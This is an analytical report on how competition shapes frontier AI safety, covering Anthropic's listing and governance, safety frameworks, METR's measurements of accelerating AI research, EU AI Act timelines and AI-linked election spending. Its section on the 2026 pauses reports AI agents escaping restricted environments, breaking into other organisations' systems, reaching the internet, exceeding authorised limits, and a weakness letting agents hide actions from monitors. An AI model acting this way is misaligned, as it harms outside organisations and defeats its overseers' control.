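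OpenAI has made the opposite choice about listing, at least for now. It filed preliminary papers in June, but in September Altman called an IPO at this point "ill-advised" and put it off to 2027 or later, as Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Primack notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, so the delay may not have been a sacrifice for safety, even though Altman also agreed that weekend that the industry should slow down. OpenAI still depends on investors while it is private, because it has to raise money from them. Anthropic could argue that a listing may even help outsiders who worry about safety, since hardly any of the figures above would be public without one.

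It is still unclear how investors would treat a company that actually slowed down. AI shares fell on the Monday after Amodei called for a slower pace, but Primack found it hard to separate the fall from moves in oil prices and interest rates. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, did not think investors would necessarily mind such calls, because neither company was offering to stop buying computing power or training models. Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months to August.

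### What Anthropic's owners and trustees can stop

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It warns investors that this purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

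The legal form permits caution but does less to require it. Directors who hold back a profitable model can answer an angry shareholder by pointing to the company's public purpose. The law does less to deter them from releasing a dangerous model, because under Delaware's corporation law only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with that purpose. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom the model might harm cannot bring that claim if they own no shares.

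Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed for five independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* set out how Anthropic divides the votes among five kinds of share:

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |
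| Class F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three directors |
| Class A | The public and other investors | The remaining 49.9% |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| Class N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | In general, nothing |

Under this arrangement, outside shareholders cannot remove the board for being too careful, even if they all agree, and neither can a hostile buyer. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it could replace four directors with people who would. Because it does not manage the company day to day, it can stop a risky launch only if its directors hear of the risk in time and choose to act.

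The founders are harder to restrain. All seven of them, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust, though a single founder who disagreed could prevent this. In a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights", Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR. The trust therefore protects fairly well against investors and a divided leadership, but poorly against founders who have all convinced themselves that the launch is safe.

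Thezvi also doubts whether the trust would use its powers for this purpose, and describes it as being for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, will sit on the nominating committee.

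Voting rights cannot protect Anthropic from its customers and suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft invest in the company, sell it computing power, resell its models and build competing ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that their incentives may differ from its own. They can make a delay expensive even without a board seat, because Anthropic has already signed the contracts.

Employees also have a growing stake in the share price. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its shares when it listed, and each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth depends on the share price. If the company makes a cautious decision that hurts profits, Tallarita expects the price to fall and investors to complain. The employees who would have to defend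 that decision within the company would also lose money because of it.

This may not change many decisions. The founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, although nothing binds them to do so. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A higher share price still gives donors more to give away, but they have less reason to take risks to enrich themselves. Many early employees also joined because they feared AI. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

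Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it has tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Neither side identified a model that Anthropic released too early because its employees owned shares. Such an effect is plausible, but the listing is too recent for anyone to have tested it.

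### Launch dates and shorter tests

Commercial pressure is strongest in the last weeks before a release. A company that pauses training can use its machines for something else, but a finished model earns nothing while it waits for safety tests, and rivals get closer to releasing their next models. If companies do cut corners on safety, they probably do it then. The best-known cases come from 2024 and 2025, and each supports a somewhat different conclusion.

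OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported that staff had to fit the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition influenced the date. That evidence is circumstantial, and a company with no rivals can also set a date too early and refuse to move it. The evidence that OpenAI rushed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that competition was the reason.

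There is better evidence from a year later, when Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers just days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Her sources, who included people involved in the testing, blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. The sources were anonymous, and testers do not always know why managers choose a date. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could explain some of the change, because questions that once took people weeks to run can take a computer an afternoon. It would not explain all of it, because some dangers emerge only when skilled people spend a long time trying to bring them out.

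Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, some weeks later. *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, by Zeff (2025) in TechCrunch, reports that Google called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model. If so, Google tested the model on time, but outsiders had to wait to check the tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Nobody has shown that a competitor caused either decision, but both show how easily a company can avoid a promise to report on its models by deciding that the promise doesn't cover a particular release.

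All three developers now use restricted releases more. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public but limited Mythos 5.2, a variant of the same model, to vetted organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedicine. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was still being evaluated when thezvi wrote about it in late October. Earlier in the year, OpenAI let two outside groups, the nonprofit evaluator METR and Redwood Research, review its internal systems. The groups found several weaknesses, including one that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors.

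Restricted release eases the conflict between testing and revenue. A company can earn money from a few trusted customers and publicly claim the lead while it continues testing. Restricted release does not protect against a model that is dangerous before any customer has it, such as one that escapes during training. It also does not determine how much testing the company does before the first customers get access.

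### Promises that depend on rivals

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both include clauses that allow for the possibility that a rival will be less careful. These clauses are the clearest evidence that competition affects what companies promise.

The first edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, implied that the company would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic also reserved the right in that edition to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them, but readers remembered only the pause. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the third edition, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid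 slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues in the new text that if a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

In this case the company itself gives competition as its reason, which doesn't happen in any of the testing cases. The explanation is still open to doubt, because a company that only wanted more revenue would have given the same one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that Anthropic loosened its policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. That proves little, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily in those years that almost anything it did would have followed an increase.

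Anthropic's condition closely resembles the result in Armstrong's model that a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Nobody has a significant lead in a close race, so the promise does not apply when a pause would be most useful. If two companies with this policy were level, neither would have to stop, however dangerous both thought the next step was.

When OpenAI published the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that the rival has done so, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and remains more protective than the rival.

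If two developers both had this clause, the last condition would stop them from lowering their safety standards step by step in response to each other, because neither could use the other as a reason to fall below the other's level. Only a third developer without such a clause could give them a reason to lower their standards, and both could then fall to just above its level. An industry with six or more serious competitors is likely to include such a developer.

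The condition about overall risk is weaker. Once a rival's model can help people make a weapon, a second model with the same ability may add only a little danger, and OpenAI could fairly say that it had not meaningfully raised the total. If several companies reason this way, each may be right about its own contribution, but together they can still leave everyone without effective safeguards. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the condition. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not last.

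Promises that depend on what others do can still be useful. If the race is an assurance game, a believable offer to match a rival's care could be enough to make both developers careful. Such an offer needs a way to check what the rival does, and both of these clauses leave that checking to the company making the promise. They also give much more detail on when a company may do less than on when it would do more.

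Anthropic's statements to investors and to the public now differ a little in tone. Before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, and not to give in to business pressure. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whatever other developers do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic is confident that its systems are safe at its present speed. Amodei told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing to go closer to 90. However, METR found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

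A test of the policy may come soon. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger further safety requirements. Anthropic, by then a newly listed company, would have to spend time and money on those requirements while OpenAI and Google carry on.

### The pauses of 2026

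In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most valuable work without waiting for anyone else. They did this after AI agents got out of the restricted environments the companies ran them in and, in several cases, broke into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI paused first. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it halted part of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and that it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several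 weeks. Anthropic still released two new models in September and another in November.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it halted training of its most capable models and their use inside the company. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to resume. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the faults they had reported, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

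OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A month later thezvi was already looking forward to version 6.2, so OpenAI had probably lost one release and kept its place in the race. Still, it held back a finished model while Anthropic was winning customers with a better one, even though commercial pressure is supposed to prevent that.

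These episodes show that a developer can sometimes stop alone. They are weaker evidence against the race models, which predict that a developer will accept a delay if the delay only slightly reduces its chance of winning. In a rough calculation based on Gan's estimate of the contest, three developers that start level each have a one-in-three chance of winning. One that falls 11 days behind the other two still has a 32.7% chance, but if it fell a year behind, its chance would be 17%. A company could therefore pause for 11 days out of ordinary prudence and still refuse the much longer delay that a serious safety problem might need.

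The pauses also dealt with a danger to the developers themselves. An agent that escapes from OpenAI's control can damage OpenAI, and anyone can trace it back to the company. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and by mid-November California had sued it over the most serious incident. As the previous section argued, companies have good commercial reasons to prevent this kind of harm. Stopping because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, and for which no court could hold OpenAI responsible, would have been a harder test. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to that, because the warning came from internal tests.

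At a conference in November, Altman described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", and said it was bad and that the time called for more caution.

### Same race, different habits

Competition cannot fully explain how a company treats safety, because companies in the same race treat it differently. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published an edition of its *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts graded developers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta and xAI each got a D. All five were competing for the same researchers and chips and many of the same customers. Some of the difference must come from the people in charge and the promises they had made earlier.

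However, no company in that index scored above a D on planning to keep control of AI as capable as humans. They may all have scored poorly because competition pushed them to neglect this planning, or because nobody knew how to do it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Having no competitors would not give it one.

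Ratings can also fall for reasons that have little to do with rivals. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. It said it made the first cut because Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. Vague thresholds are convenient for a company in a hurry, but a company might also adopt them in good faith after finding that the old numbers did not measure the danger.

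*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other reasons why AI developers may take too little care. A company that could not pay for a catastrophe stands to lose less from one than the damage it would do. Founders of young companies tend to be optimistic. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can use the results for free. Trout also includes the race for market share, but a monopolist might be just as optimistic and unable to pay. Without rivals, it would have more time for tests but might not use that time.

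## How far do institutions lag behind AI development?

A developer without rivals could spend longer on testing, but legislatures, regulators and courts would still work at the same speed. Regulatory lag, which legal scholars also call the "pacing problem", is the time by which law and institutions trail the technology they govern. Measuring it requires a timeline of the models and a timeline of the law.

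### How quickly the models change

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that reviewed OpenAI's systems, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It has more than 200 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. Models succeed at most of the short tasks and fail more often at the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long a model can work alone.

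In January, METR (2026) reported a horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and five hours and twenty minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It estimated that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (which METR rounds to seven months), every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

The recent estimates are less certain than they look. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. Switching to a new set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, for the same period and mostly the same models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four other measures. Three accelerated with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before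 answering, and the fourth showed no acceleration.

The leading model also changes often. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. By the end of November, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 had each set a new record, so the lead changed at least five times in nine months. A regulator who spent a year studying the best model of February 2025 would have reported on a model that many others had overtaken.

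### What METR found inside Anthropic

Public releases can hide a change in the pace of AI development, because developers use new models themselves first and never sell some of them. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on test scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data.

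METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

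| Way of estimating | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Same index, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to compare. METR's team was also not unanimous on the overall judgement. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives reasons for caution, including that the index consists of tasks that are easy to mark and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

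The 1.4 figure from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) may matter more to a legislature, since a law has to deal with the whole industry. But it may be too low, because METR examined only Anthropic. Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised its figure, so other companies' unreleased models might raise theirs.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its very uncertain estimate is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. So far AI mostly helps researchers and does not replace them. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and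 now try many more.

Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produce eight times as many lines of code a day, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day still has to wait for computers to run them, and may learn nothing from them.

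Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it, but not what it was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

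He may be right, and if so the race keeps evidence from the public, because rivals would most like to have the same information that a legislature most needs. A legislature could still obtain it in confidence. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. For now, the public has to trust METR on its most worrying conclusion, that it saw no significant obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. METR itself is unsure of that conclusion, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

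Outside review also takes time. On 14 August Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had on 15 July. It wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and added in the private version that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

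METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement 113 days after the date it concerned. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. An earlier review took a similar time, with METR (2026) finding in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

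### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act shows how long deliberate governance can take even when a legislature wants to act. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Date | Stage | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Member states agree their position | 20 |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | 26 |
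| December 2023 | The two reach a political deal | 32 |
| June 2024 | Formal adoption | 38 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 |
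| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into products | 87 |

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order it off the market. Makers had legal duties for a year before that, but the Commission could not punish them for breaches.

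The high-risk duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. They too were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that talks failed on 29 April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

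The EU took about eight months to postpone duties that it had taken 38 months to adopt. Moving a date is easier than writing the duties, and companies had lobbied for the delay. The National Law Review warns businesses against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause. The law also adds new bans, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

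### How many doublings fit into the delay

At METR's long-run rate, the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months, but since 2023 it has doubled roughly every four. Dividing the length of the EU's timetable in months by seven or by four gives the number of doublings that would occur during it at each rate.

| From the proposal to | Months | Doublings at seven months | Doublings at four months |
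|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 9 | 16 |
| Stand-alone high-risk duties | 79 | 11 | 20 |
| High-risk duties for products | 87 | 12 | 22 |

Nine doublings multiply the horizon by about 500, and sixteen by about 65,000. The larger figure overstates the actual growth, because the faster rate does not go back to 2021. The faster rate may fit the postponement better, since the postponement falls entirely within the recent period. At that rate, the horizon would double four times during a 16-month delay, a sixteenfold increase. At the slower rate, it would grow about fivefold. Both estimates assume that the trend continues, which is uncertain.

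This arithmetic measures how much the technology changed while the EU worked, not how much worse the law became. In 2021 the best models could do tasks that take a person a few seconds, and a doubling from five seconds to ten is little reason to legislate. Rules also become outdated at different speeds. For example, an employer that rejects applicants because of their race does the same wrong whether it uses a simple program or GPT-6.

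In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses distinguished four problems that new technology can cause for law. People may need a new rule, or be unsure how an old one applies. A rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for having it may disappear. Showing that the EU failed would require identifying one of these problems and harm that a faster law would have prevented. Automated AI research is a reasonable candidate for a new rule, because Anthropic chose to invite METR in and decided what to publish. Counting doublings cannot establish whether the lack of such a rule has caused any harm yet.

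### Where the time goes

The Commission had to wait 63 months before it could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Legislators took 38 of those months to agree on the text. They chose to add the other 25, about two fifths of the total, to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

Drafting took longer because the subject changed. The Commission's proposal dealt with particular uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states wrote those rules during the negotiations, many of them after ChatGPT appeared. If they had finished in 2022, the EU would have had a law sooner, but it probably would not have covered the models people now worry about most. The negotiators also had to hear from businesses, trade unions, civil-rights groups and police forces, which wanted different things.

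The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but engineers need more specific technical standards to test against. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Their committees work by consensus among experts from many countries, and send drafts out for comment and a vote. The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss was still describing the Commission's guidelines as drafts in July. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), says the Omnibus was meant partly to address acknowledged problems with implementation.

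Each member state must then name authorities and compete with AI companies to staff them. It must also set up a sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The deadline is August 2027, a year later than the Act first set, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026).

Litigation can take longer than all the stages before it. The AI Act has not yet led to a long court case, but EU competition law gives some idea of how long one might take. The Commission opened its case about Google's shopping search in 2010 and fined the company in 2017, and the EU's highest court rejected Google's last appeal in 2024. A company usually has to obey an order while it appeals, so a regulator can change the company's behaviour before the case ends. But other companies may wait for the judgment before they accept the regulator's reading of the rule.

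### Tests that expire

Rules based on what a model can do need tests that distinguish between models, and tests become less able to do this as models improve. Once a model completes nearly every task in a set, evaluators can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long. In January 2026, METR added tasks to its set and doubled the number that take eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the enlarged set "nearly saturated". On 8 May, 99 days after releasing the enlarged set, METR put a notice on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

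Longer tasks would fix this for a while, but they are slow to make. To time a person on a task that takes a working week, an evaluator has to find an expert, pay for the week and hope the expert finishes. If the horizon doubles, each such measurement takes twice as long. Even with tasks ready, METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model. It does not try to evaluate every model, and in May its list of unmeasured models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

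Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems. Its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests.

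Scientific reviews also have to be produced faster. The International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for governments, was meant to appear once a year. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and two colleagues wrote in an article listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that AI was moving too fast for a yearly schedule, so they had published an early update. They could do this within the year because an update doesn't need a parliamentary vote.

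### The case that the lag is overstated

Measuring the lag by how long a proposed AI law takes to pass leaves out the laws that already apply to AI. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the internet, like horses, didn't need its own branch of law because courts could apply the general rules of property, contract and injury. AI companies likewise have to obey existing laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and hacking, whether or not the legislators who wrote them had heard of AI.

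In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted under existing data protection law and did not need a law specific to AI. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy notices and age checks.

General law works best when an identifiable person has suffered a specific harm. It is much less useful against dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, or changes inside a company that outsiders cannot see. For example, nobody could have used privacy law to find out whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed.

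Governments can also set up new bodies quickly. Britain announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and by November had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute has done practical work, including developing Inspect, the software on which METR now runs its time-horizon tests. But it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, though it can test those that companies choose to share.

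Legislators can also write rules that can be updated without a new law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its maker extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that threshold itself, unless Parliament or the member states object within a few months, and can designate other models based on their capabilities. This avoids another 38 months of negotiation, but the Commission still has to notice when the threshold is out of date. A regulator who watched only training compute would have missed Anthropic's acceleration, if METR is right that compute does not explain it.

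A threshold based on the pace of research would be more accurate, and Anthropic's early-warning threshold is roughly of this kind. But the company and METR disagreed about whether the July models had crossed it, even after months of work and with access that no regulator had. Self-updating rules therefore reduce the time spent on legislation, but they depend more on measurements that are late and disputed.

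### Fast measures and binding ones

Some measures have taken weeks or months instead of years, but with very different legal force.

| Measure | Time taken | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 2026 | 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace | None, because it is voluntary |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, 2023 | 7 months from taskforce to institute | No power to demand a model |
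| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | 4 months after ChatGPT's release | Binding on one company in one country |
| China's rules on generative AI, 2023 | 4 months from draft to application | Binding on services offered to the public |
| The EU's Omnibus, 2025–26 | 8 months from proposal to entry into force | Binding, though its main effect is to postpone duties |
| The EU AI Act, 2021–24 | 39 months from proposal to entry into force | Binding, with duties starting in stages until 2028 |

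Governments can make binding rules quickly. American states have moved faster than the EU. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. China moved fastest among the governments that wrote new binding rules, because its agencies could issue them under existing laws without waiting for a parliament. The agencies gave the public a month to comment on the draft, which is less deliberate than the European procedure, but they did soften the rules after the comments.

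Italy could act in four months only because the EU had already passed the law its regulator relied on, the General Data Protection Regulation. The Commission proposed that law in January 2012, and it began to apply more than six years later, in May 2018.

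## How do commercial interests shape the rules themselves?

Companies can deliberately lengthen the delay before rules take effect, or change the rules themselves. They can help elect friendly legislators, ask the federal government to overrule the states, ask for more time to comply, or make promises that seem to remove the need for a law. Companies tried all of these in the United States or the EU in 2025 and 2026. Their aims are usually clear, but it is seldom clear whether their spending achieved them.

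### Money in the midterm elections

An American super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports. In 2026, two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules instead of varying state laws, while Public First wants stricter oversight. The table's fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which drew on Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, and the rest comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

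| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

Anthropic provided half of Public First's money. Leading the Future got $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and another $100 million from sources tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future, though OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the networks.

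Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them were in safe seats. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). When Leading the Future's network took risks, it mostly lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that the network and a closely linked committee spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

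Money probably matters more in primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* cites a TechCrunch count that Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on them. In Montana, its network spent $877,000 on advertising to support one candidate. A beaten opponent told the Los Angeles Times, "I got crushed," but he lost by 30 points, so he might well have lost without the advertising.

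Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he blamed AI "oligarchs" for the result. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Because the side with more AI money lost, the race is poor evidence that the industry can buy a seat.

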